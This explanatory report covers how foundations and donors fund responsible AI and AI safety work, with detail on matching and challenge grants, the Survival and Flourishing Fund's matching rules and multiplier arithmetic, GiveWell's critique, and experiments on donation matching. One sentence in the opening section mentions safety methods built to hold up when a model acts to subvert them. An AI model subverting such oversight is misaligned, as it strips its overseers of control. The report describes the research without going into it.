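# Matching grants and philanthropic influence in responsible AI and AI safety

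## What foundations fund in AI and what a matching grant is

Private foundations and a few wealthy donors fund much of the work done outside companies and governments on the risks and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Their money supports university institutes, think tanks, advocacy groups and research teams that test AI systems. Some of it comes as matching grants, in which the funder promises a set amount for each dollar the recipient raises from others, up to a limit. Matching is common in fundraising, but it is especially appealing in a field with few large donors, where a grantee may want more supporters as much as more money.

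### Two bodies of work

Responsible AI is work on fairness, accountability, rights, labour and other social effects of AI in use. The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini did some of its most important early research, on racial and gender bias in facial recognition. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023), their findings persuaded Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back on the technology in 2020. Gebru later started the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from the MacArthur and Ford foundations and three other funders. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, which combines research with advocacy, has received at least $1.9 million from an overlapping group of foundations. University centres such as Harvard's Berkman Klein Center also work on responsible AI, and the AI Now Institute presses policymakers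 to hold AI companies to account.

AI safety is work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an essay by Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, lists past grants for a wide range of this work. Redwood Research develops safety methods meant to hold up even when a model acts to subvert them. Percy Liang's group at Stanford built Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators run on new models before release. Epoch AI publishes data on computing power and trends in AI. Two think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, study the security of AI hardware and trained models. Other grantees run courses and research apprenticeships. Grants have also gone to advocacy. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which had by then received most of its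 funding from Coefficient Giving, publicly warned of a risk of human extinction from AI.

Responsible AI and AI safety overlap on some topics, such as autonomous weapons and the effects of AI on jobs. Much of what is counted as AI philanthropy belongs to neither field, because it pays people to use AI. The *Chronicle*, for example, includes a $148 million programme from Eric and Wendy Schmidt to help postdoctoral researchers apply AI in the sciences. The *Chronicle* also saw technology billionaires in 2023 leaning towards AI's promise and older foundations towards its harms. This was a reporter's impression rather than a count, and two of the largest early donors to AI safety, Elon Musk and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, do not fit the pattern.

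Few of these groups could support themselves through sales. Anyone can use public data on AI models without paying, and Coefficient Giving sees "little commercial incentive" to produce it. A group that criticises AI companies would lose some credibility if it sold them its services, and Gebru set up her institute to be "free from Big Tech's pervasive influence". Sarah Myers West, AI Now's managing director, argued to the *Chronicle* that industry already dominates academic research on AI, so funders have to support the organisations trying to hold industry accountable.

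Government money only partly solves this problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body, now does the kind of work that Redwood pioneered, but hiring government researchers doesn't fund independent ones. Advocates who want to change a government's policy also have good reason not to depend on its grants. Some groups do attract commercial investment. Theorem, which builds tools for proving that AI-written code is correct, began as a research nonprofit and is now a startup with investors.

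### Kinds of funder

US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. A public charity typically raises money from many sources, or runs something like a school or a hospital. A private foundation, according to the IRS (the US tax agency), typically has one major source of money, usually a family or a corporation, and mainly makes grants to others. As a rough rule, according to Inside Philanthropy's *What is a Private Foundation?*, a public charity must show that at least a third of its contributions come from donors who each give less than 2% of its funding. An AI institute with one dominant donor may therefore have a tax reason to look for others, apart from any worry about independence.

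A donor-advised fund, by contrast, is an account inside a public charity, which has legal control of whatever the donor puts in. In an IRS example, a donor contributes $1 million, deducts the whole sum from that year's taxable income, and advises the charity in later years on where the money should go. The charity must be free to refuse the advice. These accounts have no annual payout requirement, as Canelakes noted in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), so the money may take years to reach a working nonprofit after the donor has taken the deduction.

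In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and a single process decides the grants. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, uses both a pooled fund and ordinary grantmaking. Under the plan in MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, members align some of their own grants with shared priorities, while Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages the pooled fund as fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that handles a project's money and legal duties. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on responsible AI practices, is among Humanity AI's grantees.

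A grantmaking adviser finds and investigates grants for people who own the money. The important example here is Coefficient Giving, whose largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes the adviser as Good Ventures' "outsourced foundation staff". It has directed more than $7 billion in grants across all causes since 2014. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists a public charity, donor-advised funds, a social welfare organisation and the Good Ventures Foundation among the bodies that award the grants it recommends, so searching tax filings for a single payer will miss some of the grants.

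Companies also give, under looser rules. Canelakes reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, matches the shares its employees pledge to charity, at three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. The employee's pledge triggers the match, so the charity doesn't have to raise anything. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that advocates for AI safeguards, but that is policy spending rather than charity.

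Government grants come with public accountability and the paperwork it requires. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, runs challenge grants that release federal money as recipients raise eligible gifts. Recipients must keep records of every related action and expense in case of an audit.

### Matching, challenge and conditional grants

Grants differ in how much freedom they give the recipient. An organisation can spend general support on salaries, rent or whatever research it thinks best, while a project grant pays for a named piece of work. Accountants call this limit a restriction and distinguish it from a condition. According to *Subtopic 958-605, Application of the Limited Discretion Indicator*, a staff paper from FASB, the US accounting-standards board, a recipient of restricted money is entitled to it but must use it for the stated purpose. A recipient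 of conditional money must clear some barrier before it is entitled to the money, and until then the funder can withhold it or ask for it back.

In a matching grant, the barrier is that the recipient must raise money from other donors. The matching rate is the number of dollars the funder pays for each dollar they give. Suppose a funder offers a 1x match up to $100,000, and the recipient raises $60,000. The funder pays another $60,000 and keeps the remaining $40,000, so the recipient has $120,000 in total. At 2x, the match on $60,000 would be $120,000, but the funder would pay only $100,000 because of the limit.

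In a challenge grant, the funder offers a lead gift to attract other donors and often releases it only when the recipient reaches a fundraising target. Under that condition, a recipient that raised $60,000 toward a $100,000 target would get nothing from the funder. The William G. Pomeroy Foundation's *Special Interest Challenge and Matching Grants* distinguishes the foundation's matching grants, which pay in proportion to the money raised, from its challenge grants, which pay nothing if fundraising falls short.

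A fundraising target makes the last few dollars unusually valuable. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Challenge of Challenge Grants*, a foundation trustee describes a grantee with more than $120,000 in approved grants that it could not collect until it raised another $20,000. The trustee's board was happy to supply the money, since each dollar it gave would release more than six dollars of those grants.

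Other conditional grants don't require the recipient to raise money from donors. A funder might hold back part of the money until the recipient hires a particular researcher or delivers a certain level of service. Cost sharing is easy to confuse with matching, but it requires the recipient to spend its own resources on the project. The recipient may already have those resources, so it need not find new donors. FASB staff warn that grant agreements sometimes call cost sharing "matching". Fundraisers also use "challenge" and "matching" loosely, and the trustee in Nonprofit Quarterly treats them as the same thing, so grants are better distinguished by their payment rules than by their names.

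### The 2015 grants and after

Philanthropy for this kind of work is young, and a few dates mark most of its history:

- **January 2015:** Elon Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, for research on keeping AI beneficial.
- **January 2017:** Reid Hoffman, Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation and others start a $27 million Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, announced in Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017).
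- **November 2022:** the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses, and the team at its Future Fund resigns, expecting many promised grants to go unpaid, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022).
- **November 2023:** ten foundations pledge more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023).
- **October 2025:** Humanity AI opens with a five-year commitment of $500 million, the subject of Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025).
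- **November 2026:** Anthropic lists its shares in the largest public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

The people involved in Musk's gift documented much of how the money was used. The gift followed a conference that the institute held in Puerto Rico. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, announced that most of the money was for technical research and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy. The institute invited proposals for the first $6 million and received nearly 300.

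The institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Three projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, would try to get AI systems to learn what people prefer by watching them. A Carnegie Mellon team would work on systems that explain their decisions. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reported that the awards also included $136,000 for a study of human control over AI weapons and $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre. The institute kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's money for whichever areas later looked most promising.

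Coefficient Giving raised the programme's funding from $6 million to about $7 million by adding $1,186,000. Its staff had read first-round applications with help from a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and decided that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The grant was a top-up rather than a match because it did not depend on anyone else's giving. The funder's published reasoning, in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), considers what would have happened without the grant, a question that also applies to every match. Staff thought it very unlikely that the programme would have funded the extra projects without them, because Musk had capped his contribution at $6 million from the outset. They also thought it fairly likely that some of the funded projects would have found money elsewhere. If so, the grant produced somewhat less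 than $1,186,000 of additional research. This estimate is more candid than most, but it is the funder's own and has no comparison group.

The same write-up shows how the terms of funding shaped research, perhaps unintentionally. Musk's money had to go out at $2 million a year for three years, which made shorter projects awkward to fund. Coefficient Giving suggested that some applicants lengthen their projects, and many did. The institute also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some applicants from leading institutions then withdrew strong proposals. Coefficient Giving suspected that pressure to keep budgets low was part of the reason deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, was under-represented among the winners. This is a guess, because its staff never got to ask the applicants why they withdrew.

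Matching may not bring new money into the field. In the $60,000 example, suppose that donors would have given $50,000 without a match. The match then drew only $10,000 more from them, and even that might otherwise have gone to another AI charity. The funder might also have given its $60,000 anyway. Announced totals do not show whether money is new. The White House presented the $200 million of 2023 as a commitment, while MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* described it as money that the foundations were "already investing".

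A funder can affect which questions people study, who studies them and in what terms, even without giving instructions. Agreement between funders and grantees is weak evidence of this influence, because funders look for people who already agree with them. A foundation could change the field without changing any researcher's opinions, by deciding which researchers can afford to work on it full time.

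## How matching grants work: rules, arithmetic and incentives

Anyone who offers a match has to decide which gifts count, when they must arrive and what happens if the recipient raises too little. *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's answers and outlines the algorithm that gives extra weight to applicants who ask for a match. Many recipients in the fund's grant rounds work on AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, paid for the 2025 round, the first to offer matches. He is also the funder for 2026, and the fund is offering matches again.

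### What the applicant chooses

In each round, evaluators called recommenders judge the applications, and an algorithm turns their judgements into recommended grants. An applicant can ask for some or all of its money as a Matching Pledge, the fund's name for a matching grant. The applicant proposes a matching rate from 0.25x to 4x. It also names a target for outside donations and a baseline, which is the amount it wants as an ordinary grant before any matching money. It picks one of four deadlines, from 31 December of the pledge year to 30 September of the next. It can exclude particular donors so their gifts won't count.

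If a group already gets regular money from one large donor, and that donor's next cheque counted towards the match, the group could collect the match without finding anyone new. Excluding that donor prevents this, though it also makes the pledge harder to claim.

Applicants who choose a lower matching rate must raise more to claim a pledge, but the algorithm gives their proposals more weight. To claim a $100,000 pledge, an organisation must raise $400,000 at 0.25x but only $25,000 at 4x. Of the 29 pledges in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 22 were at 1x, which the fund suggests as the default. Four were at 0.25x, and none was at 4x.

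The baseline, S, and the target determine how the fund splits each recommendation. The largest possible matching pledge, M, is the target multiplied by the matching rate. The first S dollars of a recommendation are an ordinary grant, the next M dollars are a matching pledge, and anything above S + M is an ordinary grant again.

The fund illustrates this with an imaginary Beta Institute, which asks for a $35,000 baseline and a 2x match on $50,000 of outside donations, so S is $35,000 and M is $100,000. The fund gives the split at three levels of recommendation, and the last two columns below follow from the 2x rate.

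| Recommended | Ordinary grant | Matching pledge | Outside money needed to claim it all | Total raised if fully claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | none | none | $20,000 |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 | $32,500 | $132,500 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 |

A $20,000 recommendation doesn't reach the baseline, so there is nothing to match. With a $100,000 recommendation, the institute gets its baseline and has to raise money for the rest. A $250,000 recommendation uses up the whole pledge, and the last $115,000 comes without conditions.

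The baseline insures the institute against weak fundraising. If the institute raised nothing, it would still keep $35,000 of the $100,000 recommendation. With a baseline of zero it would keep nothing, and with a baseline of $100,000 it would keep the full amount but have no match to offer donors.

Some of the money may arrive earlier through a Speculation Grant, which the fund makes before the main round ends. The fund deducts this award from the ordinary grant first, and from the pledge only if the award exceeds the ordinary grant. If the Beta Institute had already received $20,000 this way, the $100,000 recommendation would give it another $15,000 as an ordinary grant and the same $65,000 pledge.

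### Which gifts count and when the money comes

A gift counts towards the match if it is real money from an identifiable donor who wants the project to succeed. The recipient must receive it after the fund announces the pledge and before the deadline. It can't come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, from Tallinn, or from an organisation passing on Tallinn's money. Otherwise the size and type of donor don't matter, so a company or a large foundation can release the match as well as a hundred individuals.

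These dates give donors a reason to wait, because a gift that arrives after an organisation applies but before the fund announces its pledge doesn't count. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says a round takes six to eight months, so a donor who expects a match may hold back money that the organisation could have used in the meantime. If a gift is spread over several years, only the part the organisation receives by the deadline counts.

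After each quarter, the recipient can send the fund copies of its acknowledgments to donors. The fund checks them, and then Tallinn sends the matching money. Donors may have some paperwork too. AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps people start careers in the field, asked donors to email a receipt and agree that the fund could contact them.

Unlike a typical challenge grant, the pledge matches partial amounts, with a minimum matching payment of $10,000 per quarter. To reach that minimum, a recipient must raise $5,000 at 2x, $10,000 at 1x or $40,000 at 0.25x. A small group that chose a low rate to strengthen its application could struggle to reach it.

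The pledge isn't legally binding, even after the recipient has raised the money. It comes from Tallinn, not the fund, and he has final approval of each payment. The fund describes the pledge as a strong intention, but says practical difficulties or problems found during checks could still prevent payment. It also reserves the right to change the rules. A cautious finance director would probably not budget for the match until the money arrived.

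### The leverage multiplier

The fund wants applicants to ask for matches, so its algorithm favours those who do. The algorithm relies on marginal value functions, which are curves showing how much a recommender thinks one more dollar would be worth to an organisation at each level of funding. It uses them as follows:

1. It works out how much each organisation would receive if nobody had asked for a match.
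2. It calculates the value of that money from the recommenders' curves.
3. It calculates the expected value again, this time adding the outside dollars attributed to the match. This depends on the rate, the baseline and the share of the pledge that the organisation will probably claim.
4. It divides the result of step 3 by the result of step 2. The answer is the organisation's leverage multiplier, which is 1 for an organisation without a match.
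5. It multiplies each recommender's curve for that organisation by the multiplier.
6. It divides up the money again, using the new curves.

A multiplier of 2 affects which organisation gets the next dollar rather than doubling the grant. Suppose a recommender values another dollar at 6 points for one group and 10 points for a second. If only the first group has a match, with a multiplier of 2, its score rises to 12 and it moves ahead. The second group may then get less than it would have without matching, though its loss may not equal the first group's gain, because Tallinn can increase the total.

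A simplified formula, which is an illustration and doesn't come from the fund, gives an idea of how large the boost could be. Assume that every dollar is equally valuable to the organisation, that all its money comes as a pledge of P dollars, and that it claims the whole pledge at rate r. It must raise P/r from outside donors. Without the match, the money is worth P. With the match, it is worth P + P/r. Dividing the second by the first gives:

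multiplier = 1 + 1/r

The multiplier is therefore 5 for a 0.25x match, 2 for a 1x match and 1.25 for a 4x match. These figures are close to upper limits, and actual multipliers should usually be lower.

One reason is that extra money tends to become less useful. Suppose an organisation gets one point of value per dollar from the first $100,000, half a point per dollar from the next $100,000, and nothing from any more. A fully claimed $100,000 pledge at 1x would have a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 2. At 0.25x, the organisation would raise another $300,000 that it couldn't use, so the multiplier would still be 1.5 instead of 5.

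If an organisation claims a share c of its pledge, and unclaimed money counts for nothing, the simplified multiplier becomes c × (1 + 1/r). The multiplier is 1, so the match gives no advantage, when the organisation claims 20% of its pledge at 0.25x, 50% at 1x or 80% at 4x. This break-even share is smaller at lower match rates, but reaching it takes more fundraising. For a $100,000 pledge, the organisation would have to raise $80,000 at 0.25x, compared with $20,000 at 4x.

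Ordinary grant money also reduces the boost, because it doesn't require any outside donations. If the Beta Institute's whole grant came as a 2x match, its simplified multiplier would be 1.5. With its $35,000 baseline, the multiplier is 1.325 at the $100,000 recommendation and 1.2 at $250,000.

### Matches that nobody announces

A funder can create a match without offering one by limiting the share of a budget it will cover. If a foundation will pay at most a share s of an organisation's budget, outside donors must pay at least 1 − s. Each outside dollar then allows the foundation to add up to s/(1 − s) dollars.

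With a 40% limit, the foundation can give up to about 67 cents for each dollar raised elsewhere. With a 50% limit it can give up to $1, and with a 60% limit, $1.50. An organisation that has raised $600,000 elsewhere could get up to $400,000, $600,000 or $900,000 under these limits.

Coefficient Giving describes a similar situation, in which many of its top grantees want Good Ventures, or any other single source, to provide only a minority of their funding. It estimates that each dollar from another funder can allow Good Ventures to contribute about one more dollar, which is what the formula gives for a limit close to half. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered formal 1:1 matches to encourage grantees to find more donors. It invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to AI safety to ask about matching opportunities.

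Under this formula, the more an organisation limits Good Ventures' share of its budget to protect its independence, the less matching money each dollar from other donors brings in. A group that would take only 20% of its budget from Good Ventures could offer other donors a match of just 25 cents per dollar.

The implicit match also works only if the funder would give more without the limit and the organisation has a use for the money. If an organisation needs exactly $1 million and already has it, another outside dollar may replace one of the foundation's. The foundation can then spend that dollar elsewhere, which may be good for the field, but the organisation has no more money than before.

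A promise to cover a share of a funding gap can have a similar effect, as *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) pointed out. Coefficient Giving had described an approach called splitting, in which a large donor pays a fixed percentage of what a charity still needs in a given year. The large donor doesn't cut that year's gift when a small donor gives more, but unmet needs can carry over. If a small donor gives an extra $100,000 this year, next year's gap may be $100,000 smaller. A large donor who covers half of that gap will then give $50,000 less, so the small donor's gift adds only $50,000 over the two years.

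### Does a match double a gift?

Fundraisers often tell donors that a 1x match doubles their gift. This accurately describes who pays what until the pledge runs out. But it also implies that the donor caused the second payment, and whether that is true depends on what everyone else would have done.

For a start, other donors might have claimed the match anyway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, had a $1.6 million match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in late 2025. MIRI (2025) told donors that it would receive the money only if donations matched it. By the final count in MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), donors gave $1,802,437, about $202,000 more than the match required. If all these gifts were eligible, no single gift smaller than that changed the size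 of the match. The remaining gifts would have been enough. (MIRI's first count, in January, was only just over $1.6 million, so the true margin under the fund's rules on dates may have been thinner.)

Donors couldn't have known this in advance. MIRI had raised only $514,853 before 25 December, and $582,427 arrived on the last day of the year. A donor who thought on Christmas Eve that the fundraiser had a 60% chance of falling short of the match could have expected a $100 gift to bring in about $60 of matching money, rather than $100.

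The lead funder has a similar problem, because some outside gifts would have come without the match. The Survival and Flourishing Fund counts gifts promised before the pledge existed, provided the money arrives afterwards, and gifts from people who have never heard of the match. If a foundation had already promised the Beta Institute $50,000, the institute could use that gift to claim its entire $100,000 pledge at 2x without persuading anyone to give more.

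The simplified multiplier formula treats every outside dollar as new. If only half of them are new, a fully claimed 1x match has a multiplier of 1.5 rather than 2. Crediting the funder with all of them also leads to double counting. At 1x, the funder and the outside donor can each say that their dollar produced two, although the organisation has received two dollars in total rather than four. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, warns that the more leverage donors claim to have over other people's money, the more likely it is that someone else is leveraging them.

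### GiveWell's objection

The best-known criticism of matching is about what the lead funder would have done otherwise. In 2011, GiveWell's *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving* explained why the organisation had decided not to offer matches, even though it expected them to raise more money. Several donors were planning six-figure gifts to its recommended charities and would almost certainly have agreed to call them matches. But they were going to give anyway, so telling other people that they could double their own gifts would have felt dishonest.

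GiveWell called this illusory matching and guessed that it was typical, but had no data on how common it was. Some people disagreed based on their own experience. One donor commented that successful matches had always led to a larger gift than originally planned.

GiveWell accepted that some matches are real. In what it called coordination matching, a funder will help pay for a project that needs a certain sum, but only if others supply the rest, because part of the sum would be useless. Even so, a small donor's dollar is matched only if the whole campaign succeeds.

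In influence matching, the funder would withhold the money unless others gave. A donor's dollar therefore brings in another dollar, but GiveWell still thought donors should be wary, because the funder is steering them towards a charity they might not have picked. If the tactic works, funders will also have a reason to attach conditions to gifts they would otherwise have made unconditionally. Vipul Naik replied in the comments that the funder pays for this influence, much as a supplier does by offering a charity a 50% discount. GiveWell agreed that the comparison was close and said the effect on future incentives might outweigh the immediate gain.

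A real match therefore seems to need a funder who is prepared to do something worse with the money. Guy Srinivasan, who had contributed to a match for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), went as far as declaring that any unmatched part of the money would go to partying. GiveWell thought this sounded like extortion.

In 2020 GiveWell changed its policy and began running regular matching campaigns. In a trial in late 2019, 740 new donors had matched all of the $250,000 offered by four donors. GiveWell now looked at the giving histories of the donors funding the match, asked them only for money they would not otherwise have given, and planned to return whatever went unmatched. It admitted that it would get harder to verify that the money was additional, since these donors might learn to hold back their usual gifts until a match was available.

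Jeff Kaufman, whose wife was on GiveWell's board, argued in *GiveWell Donation Matching* that GiveWell was mostly taking donors at their word. It could have turned down a fraction of the offers and checked whether the money went to something equally good. Kaufman also thought success would be worse than failure, because GiveWell would then be encouraging people to threaten to spend money badly.

An earlier essay, Kaufman's *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, is more helpful for judging a particular match because it treats counterfactual validity as a matter of degree. At one end, the funder cancels out the donor's gift, for instance by topping up any shortfall. At the other, the funder would otherwise have spent the money on something the donor considers much less valuable. In between, the funder would have supported something about as good.

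Tallinn's pledges probably fall somewhere in the middle for most donors. If MIRI had failed to claim its $1.6 million, the money would have stayed with Tallinn, who funds dozens of other AI safety groups. Donors therefore had good reason to value the match if they thought MIRI far better than those groups, but much less reason if they thought them all about equally good, even though the match was real for MIRI.

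### Deferring to other donors

Besides raising new money, a funder might honestly offer a match because it is unsure how much an organisation deserves and wants to take other people's opinions into account. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's stated aims include deferring to other donors "to some extent" on how much a grantee should receive and making grantees more independent.

Coefficient Giving gave the same reason for a match it offered in 2023 to two grantmaking funds run by EA Funds, which belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good. Coefficient Giving had been supplying much of the two funds' money, and it replaced its fixed grant with a 2x match of up to $3.5 million for each fund over six months. Claire Zabel, then a senior programme officer there, explained that the match was meant to amplify the judgement of outsiders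 who had assessed the funds and liked them, and that donors shouldn't read it as a strong endorsement. Zabel also said that the matching money would otherwise probably go to other grants in the same part of the portfolio, so donors who read this could work out how much the match was worth.

The programme aims to attract new money, defer to other donors' judgement and make grantees less dependent on Tallinn, but its rules on eligible gifts serve the last two aims better than the first. Matching gifts from people who don't know about the match makes little sense as a way to attract new money. Those gifts are, however, the best evidence available of what other donors think, because nobody offered their donors a bonus. Any outside gift also makes a grantee less dependent on Tallinn, whether or not the donor knew about the match.

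A match can also test how widely people support an organisation. Stephen Weinstein suggested in a comment on GiveWell's post that a wealthy donor might overrate the opera, and could avoid this by requiring gifts from small donors first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules are a weak test because one foundation could claim an entire pledge. Coefficient Giving set stricter terms in 2023, refusing to match funders who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel wrote that matching these funders could have made the funds more dependent on existing major donors.

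### Who gains power

A match gives outside donors some say in where the lead funder's money goes. Donors who give more have more say, which favours the rich, and they can choose only among organisations that the lead funder has already approved. In Tallinn's rounds, approval has several stages. To be sure of consideration, an applicant needs a Speculation Grant from someone chosen by Tallinn or by an adviser to the fund. Recommenders then evaluate the application. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn decides how much weight to give each recommender, can adjust the final amounts, and can make grants that the process didn't recommend.

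Applicants don't have to ask for a match, but those who don't are at a disadvantage when their competitors have multipliers above 1. Tallinn's process therefore affects how organisations raise money from other people, as well as how they spend Tallinn's.

The same judgements can also influence donors outside the match. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund published what its algorithm would have recommended with another $5 million or $15 million to spend, and invited other donors to use the list. This is an easy way to help donors who have no time to investigate charities. But if many of them follow the list, grantees will have more donors without many more independent opinions behind their funding.

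Organisations with rich or enthusiastic supporters gain the most from matching. They benefit twice, because the fund's algorithm gives a larger boost to applicants who are likely to claim their pledges, and the fund then pays them when they do. MIRI had not run a fundraiser for six years, but 155 of its roughly 350 donors in 2025 had given before, and they supplied 62% of the donations. A new group doing equally good work would have had no past donors to ask. It could ask for a higher rate to make the pledge easier to claim, but its multiplier would then be smaller.

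Recipients can fare differently on the same matching terms, as the two funds in the 2023 match did. When the match began, EA Funds expected donors to give about $120,000 a month to its Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on AI and other catastrophic risks, and about $67,000 a month to its Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement. By late December, the Long-Term Future Fund had filled its match. The Infrastructure Fund had reached only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million, and EA Funds expected it to miss the January deadline. The Long-Term Future Fund may have done better because it started with more donors. Donors may also have thought its grants were better, which is what the match was supposed to reward.

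## What field experiments show about matching

EA Funds knows what donors gave during its 2023 match but not what they would have given without one. To find that out, a charity has to offer a match to some donors, chosen at random, and compare their giving with that of the rest. Economists have run such experiments for more than twenty years, usually by changing a paragraph in a fundraising letter. In most of them, letters that offer a match raise somewhat more than ordinary letters. It is much less clear whether a match raises more than telling donors that the charity has already received a large gift.

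### A match compared with an ordinary letter

*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports the best-known experiment. In August 2005, a liberal American nonprofit that works on civil liberties wrote to 50,083 past donors, leaving out anyone who had given more than $1,000. A third of the recipients got the usual four-page letter. The rest got the same letter with an added paragraph saying that a fellow member would match each dollar they gave with $1, $2 or $3.

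| Letter | People who gave | Given per letter | Received per letter, including the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| 1x match | 2.1% | $0.94 | $1.87 |
| 2x match | 2.3% | $1.03 | $3.08 |
| 3x match | 2.3% | $0.94 | $3.75 |

Across the three matching letters, donors gave 97 cents of their own money per letter sent, 19% more than without a match. All of the increase came from extra donors, since the average gift was slightly smaller. The rise in the number of donors is statistically solid, but the rise in dollars is less certain because the difference of about 15 cents is slightly less than twice its standard error.

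Karlan and List found no sign that a richer match attracts more money, although fundraising handbooks had advised that it does. Their experiment was large, but so few people answer fundraising letters that it could still have missed a moderate effect. Judging by the standard errors, the 3x letter might bring in about a quarter more or a quarter less than the 1x letter.

Later studies mostly found the same. *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions* (Epperson and Reif, 2019) reviewed the experiments and found no field study in which raising a match rate that already worked significantly increased donors' own gifts further. In one of those studies, a German bus company asked customers to pay to offset their trip's carbon emissions. A match of a third had no effect, a 1x match led more people to pay, and a 3x match did no better than 1x.

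A high rate is therefore an expensive way to attract small donors. In the 2005 mailing, the matching donor owed 94 cents per letter at 1x and $2.81 at 3x, although both rates raised the same amount from other donors. A high rate also does little to reduce a recipient's dependence on its main funder, who supplies half the money from a 1x match and three-quarters from a 3x match.

The match raised giving per letter by 55% in states that George W. Bush won in 2004 but had almost no effect in states that John Kerry won. Nobody has established why. Karlan and List suggest that people's political surroundings affect how they respond to a match, which is plausible for a liberal civil liberties group but hard to apply to other charities.

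A bigger problem is that people who got the matching letters learned both that their gifts would bring in more money and that somebody else thought the cause was worth a large gift. The ordinary letter mentioned neither, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

### A match compared with an announced gift

Announcing a large gift can greatly increase donations even without a match. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested this on 3,000 households during a university's fundraising campaign. They varied the amount of seed money, a lead gift that the charity has before it asks the public. Contributions were nearly six times as high when seed money covered 67% of the goal as when it covered 10%.

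There are two common explanations. If a project needs a fixed sum, people may hold back because they doubt that others will give enough, and seed money makes success look more likely. Or a large gift may signal that someone has looked into the project and thinks it is good. This signal should matter more for open-ended work such as research, which has no fixed price.

Rondeau and List (2008), in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, compared a lead gift directly with a match. In 2004, the British Columbia chapter of the Sierra Club of Canada, an environmental group, wrote to 3,000 supporters about expanding a schools programme. One version of the letter sought to raise $5,000 and mentioned no lead gift. Another said a donor had already committed $2,500 of the $5,000. Rondeau and List call this a challenge gift, although the donor attached no condition to it. A third version offered to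 match the first $2,500 in donations dollar for dollar. All the letters promised refunds if the campaign missed its target.

The announced gift brought in $1,620 from 37 donors, the match $1,235 from 36, and the letter with no lead gift $1,375 from 30. None of the statistical tests found a significant difference between the announced gift and the match. The totals were so small that one donor could change them a lot. One supporter who received the letter announcing the gift sent a $400 cheque and then withdrew it as a mistake, and Rondeau and List left it out. None of the campaigns reached its target.

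A fourth letter asked for only $2,500 and raised $945, compared with $1,620 for the challenge letter. Rondeau and List treat the difference as evidence that announcing a lead gift increases donations, since both campaigns needed $2,500 from supporters. But the challenge letter also described a $5,000 project. Donors who got the $5,000 letter with no lead gift gave $45.83 on average, compared with $43.78 in the challenge group and $27.79 in the $2,500 group. Supporters may therefore have been responding mainly to the larger stated need.

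A much larger test took place in June 2006, when the Bavarian State Opera in Munich wrote to recent ticket buyers asking them to support music workshops for disadvantaged children. *Matched Fundraising* (Huck and Rasul, 2010) analyses four versions of the letter, each sent to about 3,700 people. One didn't mention a lead donor, and another announced a lead gift of €60,000. The other two offered the same €60,000 as a match, adding either €0.50 or €1 for each euro given.

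| Letter | People who gave | Average gift | Average received per donor, including the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lead gift | 3.7% | €74 | €74 |
| €60,000 gift announced | 3.5% | €132 | €132 |
| 0.5x match | 4.2% | €101 | €151 |
| 1x match | 4.2% | €92 | €185 |

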